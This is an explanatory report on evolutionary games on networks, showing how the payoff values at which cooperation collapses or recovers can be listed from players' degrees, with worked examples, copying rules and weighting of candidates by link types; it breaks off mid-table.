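# Predicting from a network's degrees the payoff values at which cooperation collapses or recovers

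## The games, networks and copying rules behind the predictions

Evolutionary games on networks are mathematical models of how cooperation spreads or dies out among players who each interact with only a few others. Each player occupies one point in a network, plays a two-player game with each player linked to it (its neighbours), and occasionally copies a neighbour, usually one that earned more. Researchers use these models to study what share of players end up cooperating and how that share depends on the game's payoffs.

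The share of players who cooperate often stays level over a range of payoffs, then rises or falls sharply at one value. In *Predicting transitions in cooperation levels from network connectivity* (2021), Zhuk, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues proposed that the values at which these jumps can happen follow from the players' numbers of neighbours, so one can list them without simulating the game. The accuracy of such a list depends on the game, the network and the copying rule, and papers in this field differ on all three.

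### The games

Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player earns R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and P (the punishment) for mutual defection. Most work on network degrees uses one of two special cases, the donation game or a simplified game with a single adjustable payoff.

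| Player's move, neighbour's move | Player's payoff | Donation game | Simplified game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cooperate, cooperate | R | b − c | 1 |
| cooperate, defect | S | −c | 0 |
| defect, cooperate | T | b | T |
| defect, defect | P | 0 | 0 |

The order of the four payoffs determines what kind of conflict the players face. The table below covers games in which two cooperators earn more than two defectors (R > P).

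| Game | Payoff order | Better reply to a cooperator | Better reply to a defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | R > T and P > S | cooperate | defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | cooperate | cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Snowdrift is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. For the Stag Hunt, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field by Szabó and Fáth, gives the example of hunters who earn 5 each if both go for the stag and 4 each if both settle for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player does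 best by matching the other, and the risk is being the only one to cooperate. In Harmony, cooperating always earns a player more, so there is no conflict.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its neighbour a benefit b, with b > c > 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which switching to defection saves exactly c, whatever the neighbour does. Who earns more than whom depends only on the ratio b/c. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) divides all four payoffs by b − c, which sets R to 1, T to b/(b − c) and S to −c/(b − c). When c = 1, raising b from 3 to 11 lowers T from 1.5 to 1.1 and raises S from −0.5 to −0.1. A higher b/c therefore reduces both the temptation to defect (T) and the loss of a cooperator who meets a defector (S).

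The simplified game fixes R = 1 and S = P = 0 and varies only T, with T > 1. Payoffs are easy to count because a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns m in total, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT. The game lies on the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma because both moves earn nothing against a defector. Szabó and Fáth report that making S slightly negative does not qualitatively change the behaviour on a lattice. Many papers use b for the temptation in this game, which readers can mistake for the benefit. The two have opposite effects, since a higher temptation hurts cooperators and a higher benefit helps them. Using T for the temptation and b for the benefit avoids this confusion.

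### Degrees and networks

A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. The degree distribution gives the share of players with each degree. A list of the distinct degrees leaves out these shares, so a network in which half the players have degree 3 and half have degree 5 has the same list as one in which nearly all have degree 3 and the rest have degree 5.

A neighbour has on average more links than a random player. For example, if one player is linked to each of four others, who have no other links, the five degrees are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is 8/5, or 1.6. The average degree of a player's neighbours is 4 for each outer player and 1 for the central player, and the mean of these five figures is 17/5, or 3.4. This mean is higher because a player with many links is a neighbour of many other players.

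A second common way to count, which gives a different number, is to choose a link at random and then one of its two ends. The central player sits at four of the eight link ends, so the average degree is 2.5. This is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree (here 4 divided by 1.6). Both versions equal the ordinary average when everyone has the same degree and exceed it otherwise.

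Degree correlation measures whether linked players tend to have similar degrees (positive) or dissimilar ones (negative). The usual measure ranges from −1 to 1. The five-player star scores −1 because each link joins the player of degree 4 to a player of degree 1. Two networks can have the same degree distribution but different degree correlations. Zhuk and colleagues, for instance, varied the correlation from about −0.7 to nearly 1 by rewiring networks of players with degrees 2 and 3 without changing any player's degree.

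Four kinds of network recur in the simulations:

- A lattice is a regular grid, usually with opposite edges joined so that nobody sits on a boundary. On a square lattice each player has either four neighbours or, if diagonals count, eight.
- A random regular network also gives everyone the same degree but otherwise places the links at random. It has few short loops, so the surroundings of any player look like a branching tree.
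- An Erdős–Rényi network links every pair of players with the same probability, and most degrees fall near the average.
- In a scale-free network the share of players with degree k falls off roughly as a power of k. Most players have few links and a handful, the hubs, have very many. The standard recipe adds players one at a time and links each newcomer preferentially to players that already have many links.

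### From games to total payoffs

A player with several neighbours earns several payoffs per round. The accumulated payoff is their sum, and the averaged payoff is that sum divided by the player's degree. For example, a cooperator with ten neighbours, four of whom cooperate, might be linked to a defector whose only other neighbour also defects. In the simplified game with T = 1.5, the cooperator has the higher accumulated payoff (4 against 1.5) but the lower averaged payoff (0.4 against 0.75).

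If everyone has the same degree, the choice between accumulated and averaged payoffs hardly matters, because averaging only scales down all payoff differences by a common factor, as Maciejewski and colleagues show. When degrees are unequal, the choice can determine the outcome. The reputation of scale-free networks for supporting cooperation rests largely on accumulated payoffs, which let a cooperating hub earn a high total and attract imitators. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, simulations divided each player's total by its degree raised to a power between 0 (accumulated) and 1 (averaged). Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell steadily as the power rose, at every temptation tried between 1 and 2. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) followed populations that began with few cooperators and found that a higher average degree lowered cooperation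 under accumulated payoffs and raised it under averaged ones, narrowing the gap.

Theorists often add a constant to all four payoffs to make P equal zero. This changes no comparison between players when payoffs are averaged, but it can when they are accumulated, because adding 1 to each entry gives a player of degree 10 ten extra points and a player of degree 2 only two. A threshold worked out for one matrix therefore may not hold for a shifted one, even though both describe the same game between two people. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number preserves the order of earnings whether payoffs are averaged or accumulated.

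### Copying rules

Players may all update their behaviour at once (synchronous updating), or one randomly chosen player may update at a time. Szabó and Fáth associate synchronous updating with organisms that have distinct generations, and one-at-a-time updating with people who change their minds independently. The two methods can produce quite different patterns. For example, on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours and copies the best earner nearby, a lone defector among cooperators repeatedly grows into a block of nine and shrinks back to one when T is between 1 and 7/5, but only if all players update at once.

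Under pairwise comparison, a player picks one neighbour at random and compares payoffs. Most studies turn the difference into a probability of copying with the Fermi function, borrowed from physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/θ))

Here Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own, and θ is the noise. When the two payoffs are equal, the player copies half the time. The probability of copying is about 73% if the neighbour is ahead by θ and about 27% if the neighbour is behind by θ, so players sometimes copy someone who earns less. This becomes rare as θ shrinks, and at θ = 0 only the order of the two payoffs matters.

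Under proportional imitation, the player also picks a random neighbour, but copies it only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, this rule leads to the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. In that equation, a behaviour spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

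Unconditional imitation is a deterministic rule in which a player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour's payoff is strictly higher than its own. Zhuk and colleagues simulate a hybrid rule, in which a player also looks to its highest-earning neighbour but copies it only with a Fermi probability.

Death-birth replacement comes from biology. A random player dies, and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. Each neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness, a positive number that grows with payoff. The dead player's own payoff has no effect. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the Fermi rule makes the same kind of weighted random choice, but between a player and one neighbour instead of among all the neighbours. Death-birth replacement also favours hubs even before any game is played. In the five-player star, an outer player dies four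 times out of five, and a copy of the central player always replaces it. The best-known threshold based on average degree, that b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours, assumes death-birth replacement.

### Reading a cooperation curve

Studies usually plot the long-run share of cooperators against a payoff value. The share falls as T increases and rises as b/c increases, so the point of interest is where cooperation collapses in a plot against T and where it recovers in a plot against b/c.

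*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) reports a clear collapse of cooperation. The simulations used 10,000 players of degree 8, the simplified game with accumulated payoffs, synchronous unconditional imitation, and a random start with about half the players cooperating. Each point averages 1,000 runs of 100 steps. On a square lattice, the share of cooperators fell from about 0.43 at T = 1.60 to 0.21 at 1.65 and 0.0002 at 1.67. On a random regular network, it stayed near 0.92 up to T = 1.10, fell to 0.19 by 1.45, and was around 0.001 from 1.55 onwards.

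To study recovery, Zhuk and colleagues ran the donation game with averaged payoffs and c = 1 on networks of 600 players with average degree 4. As b rose, cooperation increased in steps on both Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks, though the plateaus were flatter and clearer on the Erdős–Rényi networks. Unusually, each player in these runs could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another.

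An average over many runs can hide how individual runs ended. The lattice average of 0.0002 at T = 1.67 equals about two cooperators per run, but the smallest group that survives at that temptation has nine members, so at least three runs in four must have ended with no cooperators.

### Why clusters survive and curves have steps

These lattice simulations use a model from 1992, in which Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid to play the simplified game with their neighbours. May explains in *Necessity and Chance* that each site then passes to whichever player had the highest total among the old occupant and its immediate neighbours. The players have no memory, and the model is deterministic once the starting arrangement is set. Cooperators persisted on the grid, whereas in a population where partners meet at random, defectors always earn more than cooperators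 and imitation wipes cooperation out.

The reason is visible at a straight border between a region of cooperators and a region of defectors, where each player has eight neighbours. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while cooperators one row further in earn 8. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, 5 exceeds 3T, so the border defectors copy the cooperators facing them and the cooperating region grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the border defector earns more than the cooperator beside it, but the border does not move because that cooperator copies the higher-earning cooperator behind it. If T is above 8/3, 3T exceeds 8 and the defectors advance.

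A cooperator in a cluster can thus survive while earning less than a neighbouring defector, provided one of its cooperating neighbours earns more than that defector. Segovia-Martin shows that this also protects small clusters, using the example of a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors. The centre earns 8, the sides 5, the corners 3 and the best-placed defector outside 3T, so the block grows when T is below 5/3, keeps its size up to 8/3 and shrinks above that. Cooperators have this protection under unconditional imitation but not under pairwise comparison, where a border cooperator would eventually compare itself with a defector and, for T above 5/3, would probably copy it.

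The steps come from the same counting. With eight neighbours, a cooperator can earn only m and a defector only nT, where m and n are whole numbers from 0 to 8. As T rises, which of them earns more can change only where m equals nT, which makes T a ratio of two whole numbers no larger than eight, such as 8/7, 7/5 or 5/3. Every comparison has the same result for all values of T between two consecutive ratios, so runs at any two of these values from the same starting arrangement match move for move, and the curve is flat.

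In Nowak and May's best-known runs, each site also plays against itself, which adds one point to every cooperator's total. At a straight border, a cooperator now earns 6 and a defector earns 3T, so clusters of cooperators grow when T is below 2. A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, while the best cooperators nearby earn 9, so blocks of defectors grow at their corners when T is above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, both kinds of cluster expand into each other. May reports that the pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement.

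Segovia-Martin's random regular curve appears to decline gradually between T = 1.10 and 1.50, but the simulations used values of T 0.05 apart in that range, so the decline could be a series of steps. The share of cooperators is about the same at T = 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, then drops to 0.635 at 1.15. The only ratio of whole numbers up to eight between 1.10 and 1.15 is 8/7, about 1.143. Every player on the lattice also has degree 8, so the same ratio applies there, yet cooperation on the lattice stays high until T is close to 1.6.

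## Listing the payoff values at which cooperation can change

On a lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, cooperation can change only at payoff values where a cooperator's total payoff equals a defector's. The same condition gives a list of payoff values for any network and any two-player game with two moves. Making the list requires knowing the degrees that occur in the network, the payoffs that stay fixed and the copying rule.

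### The static condition

Consider a cooperator with degree k_C, of whose neighbours m cooperate, and a defector with degree k_D, of whose neighbours n cooperate. With accumulated payoffs, the cooperator earns R from each of its m cooperating neighbours and S from each of the other k_C − m. The defector earns T from each of its n cooperating neighbours and P from each of the other k_D − n. The two earn the same when

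mR + (k_C − m)S = nT + (k_D − n)P

Khalil, Leyva and colleagues (2022) derive this equation for pairwise comparison in *Deterministic and stochastic cooperation transitions in evolutionary games on networks*, with m between 0 and k_C − 1 and n between 1 and k_D. They call it the static condition because it depends on the degrees and payoffs, not on who is cooperating. A payoff value is a candidate if it solves the equation for some permitted choice of degrees, m and n.

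The limits on m and n come from the copying rule. Under pairwise comparison, a player compares itself with a neighbour, so the cooperator and the defector must be linked. The cooperator therefore has at least one defecting neighbour, so m is at most k_C − 1, and the defector has at least one cooperating neighbour, so n is at least 1.

To list the candidates for T, one solves the equation for T,

T = [mR + (k_C − m)S − (k_D − n)P] / n

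and works through every pair of degrees and every permitted m and n, dropping duplicates. A study that varies S instead can solve the same equation for S.

In the simplified game (R = 1, S = P = 0), the formula reduces to T = m/n, and degrees only set the limits on m and n. The largest degree, paired with itself, allows every ratio that the smaller degrees allow, so a network with degrees 3 and 5 has the same candidate values of T as one where every node has degree 5. When S or P is not zero, smaller degrees can add new values, because the numbers of defecting neighbours then affect the totals.

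### Why nothing changes between two candidates

Khalil and colleagues point out that, without noise, the probability of copying a neighbour takes only three values: 1 if the neighbour earns more, 0 if the neighbour earns less and 1/2 if both earn the same. This probability can therefore change only when a payoff difference changes sign. Copying someone who already behaves the same way has no effect, so only comparisons between a cooperator and a defector matter.

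Each such payoff difference varies continuously with T, so it can change sign only by passing through zero, which happens only at a candidate value. Between two neighbouring candidates, each possible comparison therefore keeps the same winner.

Two simulations whose values of T lie in the same interval therefore match move for move, as on the lattice, if they start from the same arrangement and use the same random numbers to choose players. The share of cooperators is then the same in both at every moment, so its average over many runs is also the same for both values of T.

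If the share of cooperators differs between two values of T, at least one candidate must therefore lie at or between them. But a candidate can also lie there without changing the share, because the tied cooperator and defector may never be neighbours during play (the dynamic condition), or may meet so rarely that reversing the order of their payoffs makes no visible difference.

The proof holds for a population of any size, so these steps are sharp even in small networks, whereas phase transitions in physics are usually sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The proof requires a copying rule that depends only on which player earns more. Under proportional imitation, every change in T slightly shifts the probability of copying, so the curve can slope between candidates. Noise in the Fermi rule has a similar effect.

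Khalil and colleagues divide each payoff difference by T times the larger of the two degrees before computing the probability of copying. This rescales the noise but doesn't change which player has the higher payoff, so their static condition still compares accumulated payoffs.

### A worked example with degree 3

If everyone has degree 3, R = 1 and P = 0, then T = [m + (3 − m)S] / n, where m is 0, 1 or 2 and n is 1, 2 or 3. The table gives the nine results for each of two values of S.

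| S | m | Cooperator's total | T when n = 1 | T when n = 2 | T when n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

For S = 0, the candidate payoff values are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 2. For S = 0.4, they are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4.

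Khalil and colleagues simulated this case on random regular networks of 1,000 players. Half the players cooperated at the start, and each point is an average of at least 100 runs. They varied T from 0 to 2 for S = −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and every jump in cooperation coincided with a candidate value. For S = 0.4, everyone ended up cooperating just below T = 1.2. Between 1.2 and 1.8, every player kept switching between cooperation and defection. Above 1.8, very few cooperators remained. The candidate at 0.9 had no visible effect, since everyone ended up cooperating on both sides of it.

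The value 1.2 appears twice in the table for S = 0.4, so the list alone is not enough to tell which comparison causes that step. One compares a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours to a defector with one, which gives T = 3S. The other compares a cooperator and a defector with two cooperating neighbours each, which gives T = 1 + S/2. The two formulas agree only at S = 0.4. At S = 0.41 they give 1.23 and 1.205, and the value 0.6 also splits in two, so the list grows from seven candidates to nine.

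Khalil and colleagues also varied T and S together, which settles the matter. Each choice of m and n now gives a straight line in the plane of T and S, nine lines in all. The simulated plane divided into six regions with different levels of cooperation, and just four of the lines accounted for the borders:

- T = (2 + S)/3, where m = 2 and n = 3
- T = 1 + S/2, where m = 2 and n = 2
- T = 1 + 2S, where m = 1 and n = 1
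- T = 2 + S, where m = 2 and n = 1

The step at T = 1.2 therefore comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that each have two cooperating neighbours. All three lines with m = 0 are missing, so in these runs it made no visible difference whether a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours earned more than a neighbouring defector.

### Extra candidates when players copy their best neighbour

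Under unconditional imitation, a player's choice can depend on which of two neighbours earns more. Those two neighbours need not be linked to each other, which loosens the limits on m and n.

For example, the survival of a cooperator at the edge of a cluster can depend on whether a cooperator further in earns more than the defector outside. The inner cooperator's neighbours may all cooperate, so m can equal k_C. The payoff value at which the inner cooperator and the outer defector tie is therefore a candidate, though pairwise comparison would never produce it.

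The exact limits on m and n depend on whether the player comparing its neighbours cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, each neighbour has at least one cooperator next to it, so n is at least 1, and m can be as high as k_C. If it defects, m is at most k_C − 1 and n can be 0. No player can therefore have one neighbour with m = k_C and another with n = 0, because it would have to both cooperate and defect.

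These extra candidates can matter more than the others. Vainstein and Arenzon (2015), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, studied a square lattice with four neighbours each, R = 1, P = 0, T > 1 and S < 1. They let m run from 0 to 4 and n from 1 to 3, which gives fifteen lines in the plane of T and S. They left out n = 4 because a defector with four cooperating neighbours already earns the highest possible payoff. The border between high and low cooperation runs along T = 4/3, where a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, which earns 4, ties with a defector with three, which earns 3T. The cooperator has no defecting neighbours, so its payoff does not depend on S and the border stays at 4/3 whatever S is.

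The drop in Segovia-Martin's random regular curve between T = 1.10 and 1.15 is another example. The only ratio in that range is 8/7, which requires a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. The limits for pairwise comparison restrict m to 7, which makes 7/6, or about 1.167, the smallest candidate above 1. Applying those limits to these simulations would therefore leave no candidate value to explain this large drop.

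If each player also plays against itself, as in Nowak and May's best-known runs, payoffs in the simplified game are equal when m + 1 = nT. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur, 2018) lists the candidate values of T between 1 and 3, with 18 for a square lattice with eight neighbours per player and 11 for a triangular lattice with six. On the square lattice, self-play adds 9/8, 9/7, 9/5 and 9/4. Thirteen of the 18 values lie between 1 and 2 and divide that range into 14 intervals. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) also distinguished 14 regions in the cooperation curve of a lattice of 999 by 999 players.

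Crossing a candidate value can change how many players switch strategies, as well as how much the population cooperates. On a lattice of 900 players, Burovski and colleagues counted how many switched between cooperation and defection during 10,000 steps. Only 13 players switched when T was between 7/4 and 9/5, but all 900 did when T was between 9/5 and 2.

### The list does not give the direction of a change

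Cooperation can fall even when a payoff change lets cooperators win a comparison they used to lose. Vainstein and Arenzon fixed T at 1.4 on the lattice where each site has four neighbours and raised S, which can only help a cooperator in any single comparison. The share of cooperators dropped sharply between S = 0.6 and S = 0.7, then recovered.

Both ends of this dip are candidate values. With T = 1.4, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 + 3S, which reaches 2.8 at S = 0.6. A cooperator with none earns 4S, which reaches 2.8 at S = 0.7. As S rises past 0.6, cooperators with one cooperating neighbour start to earn more than these defectors, yet cooperation falls. One comparison cannot be judged in isolation, because a cooperator who wins it also changes the payoffs of everyone nearby.

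The level of cooperation on each side of a candidate payoff value also depends on how the links are arranged. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) compared lattices with random regular networks under unconditional imitation in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. With degree 4, the steps fell at the same positions on both networks and the levels of cooperation were similar. With degrees 6 and 8, the levels differed greatly, even though a lattice and a random regular network of the same degree have the same list of candidates.

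### Choosing which payoff values to simulate

Nothing changes between two adjacent candidate values, so simulating one value in each interval is enough. Vainstein and Arenzon make this point for synchronous copying without noise, and their simulations at several points within one region gave the same outcome. An evenly spaced grid can test wide intervals more often than necessary and miss narrow ones.

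A grid of payoff values can also include a candidate value, where ties occur and cooperation may differ from the level on either side. Roca and colleagues found that on the lattice where each node has eight neighbours, cooperation at T = 1.4 (7/5) differed from its level at both 1.3999 and 1.4001. A curve drawn through coarsely spaced points would make this isolated change look like a broad peak or dip.

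Round numbers are especially likely to cause ties. Segovia-Martin used 21 evenly spaced values of T from 1.00 to 2.00, and eight of them (1, 1.2, 1.25, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.75 and 2) are ratios of whole numbers up to eight. The payoffs most often used to illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, also cause ties on a lattice where each player has four neighbours. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein tabulated the average payoff of every possible cooperator and defector on such a lattice. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 3.0, and so does a defector with two. A player who has both as neighbours and copies the best earner may need a rule for breaking the tie.

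### Averaged payoffs in the donation game

Zhuk and colleagues work with the donation game and averaged payoffs. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour and receives b from a fraction m/k_C of them, so its average is bm/k_C − c. A defector pays nothing and averages bn/k_D. Setting the two equal gives

b/c = 1 / (m/k_C − n/k_D)

A cooperator earns less than a defector at any benefit unless it has a larger fraction of cooperating neighbours. The smaller the difference between the two fractions, the higher the benefit must be to make up for the cooperator's cost.

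In a network with degrees 3 and 5, each fraction of cooperating neighbours is a multiple of 1/3 or 1/5, so the difference between any two is a multiple of 1/15. If m ranges from 0 to k_C and n from 0 to k_D, the positive differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15 fifteenths. These give 11 values of b/c: 15, 7.5, 5, 3.75, 3, 2.5, 15/7, 5/3, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

Pairwise comparison allows only eight of them, because the cooperator and the defector must be neighbours.

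| Cooperator's degree | Defector's degree | Possible leads, in fifteenths | Candidate values of b/c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3, 6, 9 | 5, 2.5, 5/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 15, 7.5, 3.75, 15/7 |
| 5 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 15, 7.5, 3.75, 15/7 |

Four of the eight candidates (15, 7.5, 3.75 and 15/7) can cause a change under pairwise comparison only if at least one player of degree 3 is linked to a player of degree 5.

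When players copy their best neighbour, 1.5 and 1.25 return to the list. A player might have two neighbours of degree 5, one a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate and the other a defector with only one cooperating neighbour. The cooperator's share of cooperating neighbours is 4/5 higher, so the two tie at b/c = 1.25. If both have degree 3 instead, the difference is 2/3 and they tie at 1.5. The value 1 stays off the list because it would require a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours and a defector with none, and no player can be linked to both.

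Cooperation is impossible below the lowest value on the list. Under pairwise comparison, no cooperator can lead a neighbouring defector by more than 9/15, so if b/c is below 5/3, every cooperator earns less than each defector next to it. Without noise, no defector then ever becomes a cooperator, and on a connected network even one defector eventually converts everyone.

Under unconditional imitation, below the same value of 5/3, cooperators cannot convert any defector. Between 1.25 and 5/3 they can still survive if cooperators further inside a cluster protect them. Below 1.25 this protection fails too, because any defector then earns more than every cooperator its neighbors can see.

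Once b/c exceeds 15, even the smallest possible lead in the fraction of cooperating neighbours outweighs the cost of cooperating. Whoever has the larger fraction then earns more, and raising the benefit further has no effect.

Accumulated payoffs give a different list for the same game and network. The static condition becomes b/c = k_C/(m − n), because the cooperator pays c on each of its k_C links and a defector's links to other defectors earn nothing. For degrees 3 and 5 under pairwise comparison, this leaves only 5, 3, 2.5 and 5/3. The values that need players of different degrees disappear, so the candidate payoff values are uncertain if a study does not state how it adds up payoffs.

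### Players who treat each neighbour differently

In the simulations where Zhuk and colleagues let players treat each neighbour differently, a player has no single label, so the formula has to count the help it gives as well as the help it gets. If player i gives help to g_i of its k_i neighbours and receives help from r_i of them, its average payoff is (b·r_i − c·g_i)/k_i. Players i and j then tie when

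b/c = (g_i/k_i − g_j/k_j) / (r_i/k_i − r_j/k_j)

The numerator of this fraction is the difference in how generous the two players are, and the denominator is the difference in how much help they get. If i helps everyone and j helps no one, the numerator equals 1 and the fraction reduces to the earlier formula.

Partial cooperation, in which players can choose separately for each neighbour, makes the list longer. When everyone has degree 5 and treats all neighbours alike, pairwise comparison gives only 5, 2.5 and 5/3. Partial cooperation adds values such as 4/3, 2 and 4. The value 2, for example, arises when player i helps two more neighbours than player j does and gets help from one more.

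### When cooperation costs nothing

Zhuk and colleagues also give a shorter formula for a game in which cooperation has no cost, where each candidate value is a ratio of two neighbour counts, n/m. Because b/c is undefined when c = 0, the payoff that varies must be the temptation, T, as in the simplified game. In this report's notation, where m is the cooperator's count and n is the defector's, the formula is T = m/n.

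This formula assumes accumulated payoffs, unlike their formula for b/c. With averaged payoffs, a cooperator earns m/k_C and a defector nT/k_D, so they tie at

T = (m × k_D) / (n × k_C)

The degrees cancel only when they are equal. For degrees 3 and 5 under pairwise comparison, accumulated payoffs give two candidate values strictly between 1 and 2: 4/3 and 3/2. Averaged payoffs give six: 10/9, 6/5, 4/3, 3/2, 5/3 and 9/5. Using the shorter formula for a simulation with averaged payoffs would miss four of these.

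### The first test on networks with chosen degrees

Zhuk and colleagues first tested their predictions on 100 networks of 600 players. In some networks every player had degree 5, in others players had degree 3 or 5, and in the rest they had degree 2, 3 or 5. Every major shift in cooperation occurred at a candidate payoff value, but many candidate values produced no shift.

The match is more informative for networks with fewer candidate values. If players treat all neighbours alike and copy their best neighbour, averaged payoffs give four candidates above b/c = 1 when everyone has degree 5, ten when the degrees are 3 and 5, and 14 when they are 2, 3 and 5. With four widely spaced candidates, a shift could easily have fallen elsewhere. As the list grows, a match becomes more likely by chance, and there are more listed values at which cooperation does not change.

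Khalil and colleagues saw the same pattern with accumulated payoffs and S = 0.4. They compared networks where every node had degree 3, networks where every node had degree 4, networks that mixed degrees 4 and 7, and Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks with an average degree of 4. Networks with more distinct degrees had more candidate payoff values, but only some of these values produced a major shift in cooperation.

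Even a lattice has more candidate values when its players have unequal degrees. Vainstein and Arenzon removed players at random from their lattice, which left some of the others with fewer than four neighbours. All the lines from the full lattice remained, and the new ones included four that cross at S = 1 and T = 3/2 and one that passes through S = 1 and T = 3. These points fit the static condition for degree 3. When S = 1, a cooperator earns 1 from every neighbour, so its total equals its degree. A cooperator of degree 3 therefore ties with a defector at T = 3/2 if the defector has two cooperating neighbours, and at T = 3 if it has one.

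On networks with large hubs, the list becomes too long to be useful by itself. In the simplified game with accumulated payoffs and pairwise comparison, degrees of up to 10 give 13 candidates strictly between T = 1 and T = 2. Degrees of up to 50 give 376, which are less than 0.003 apart on average. If a simulation uses values of T 0.05 apart, each interval between them contains about 19 candidates on average, and almost any drop in cooperation will appear to match one.

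## Ranking the candidates by which degrees are linked

A list of several hundred candidate values is of little use without a way to pick out the few that matter. One way is to rank the candidates by multiplicity, the number of ways a value can arise. This assumes that a payoff tie that can occur between many different cooperators and defectors is more likely to affect the population than one that requires a single unusual pair.

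### Counting how often each value arises

To find the multiplicities, one works through every pair of degrees and every permitted combination of neighbour counts, as for the list, but keeps the duplicates. A histogram of the results shows how many combinations produce each payoff value, and the values at its peaks are the ones to check first.

The peaks occur at simple ratios because more combinations of m and n produce those values of T. In the simplified game, players add up their payoffs and copy their best neighbour, so T = m/n and m can be as high as the cooperator's degree. A cooperator and a defector, both of degree 50, tie at T = 3/2 when m = 3 and n = 2, when m = 6 and n = 4, and so on up to m = 48 and n = 32. That makes 16 combinations, whereas only one gives T = 49/33.

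These two players alone can tie at 386 values of T strictly between 1 and 2. The cutoff determines how many of these values count as peaks.

| Multiplicity must exceed | Values kept between T = 1 and T = 2 |
| --- | --- |
| no cutoff | 386 |
| 10% of the highest | 99 |
| 20% of the highest | 22 |
| 50% of the highest | 4 |

The four values in the last row are 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3. The game and the copying rule don't determine which row to use, so a researcher who picks the cutoff after seeing the simulations can make the prediction look better than it is.

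The peaks also change if players can cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others, because each player then has one count for the neighbours it helps and another for the neighbours that help it. For two players of degree 5 in the donation game with averaged payoffs, each of the four counts ranges from 0 to 5, giving 1,296 combinations. Of these, 56 produce b/c = 2, 30 produce 3, 24 produce 1.5 and 10 produce 5. If the same players treated all their neighbours alike and used pairwise comparison, 5 would be the most frequent value and neither 2 nor 3 would be possible. A histogram made for one kind of player therefore can't be used to predict the peaks for the other.

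### Weighting each value by the links that can produce it

A tally that treats all pairs of degrees alike can give most of its weight to comparisons that never happen. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator of degree k_C and a defector of degree k_D have k_C × k_D permitted combinations of neighbour counts. In a network with only degrees 2 and 50, 2,500 of the 2,704 combinations come from comparing two players of degree 50, which is impossible if the network has only one such player.

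The remedy is to weight each pair of degrees by the share of links that join them. Devlin and Treloar (2012), in *Network-based criterion for the success of cooperation in an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma*, note that a random link is k times as likely to lead to a given player of degree k as to a player of degree 1. In a network where half the players have degree 3 and half have degree 5, three eighths of all link ends therefore belong to players of degree 3 and five eighths to players of degree 5. If links ignore degree, the shares are:

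- 3–3 links: 3/8 × 3/8, or 14%
- 3–5 links: 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%
- 5–5 links: 5/8 × 5/8, or 39%

In the donation game with averaged payoffs and pairwise comparison, one can weight each candidate by dividing the share of each kind of link equally among that link's combinations of neighbour counts. A 5–5 link has 25 combinations, three of which give b/c = 5, so this value gets 3/25 of the 39% share, or 4.7%. The table also shows two networks with the same degrees but different links. Players of degree 3 link only to players of degree 5 in one network, while every link in the other joins players of equal degree.

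| Candidate b/c | Links that produce it | Degree 3 links only to degree 5 | Links ignore degree | Only equals linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3–5 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 7.5 | 3–5 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0 |
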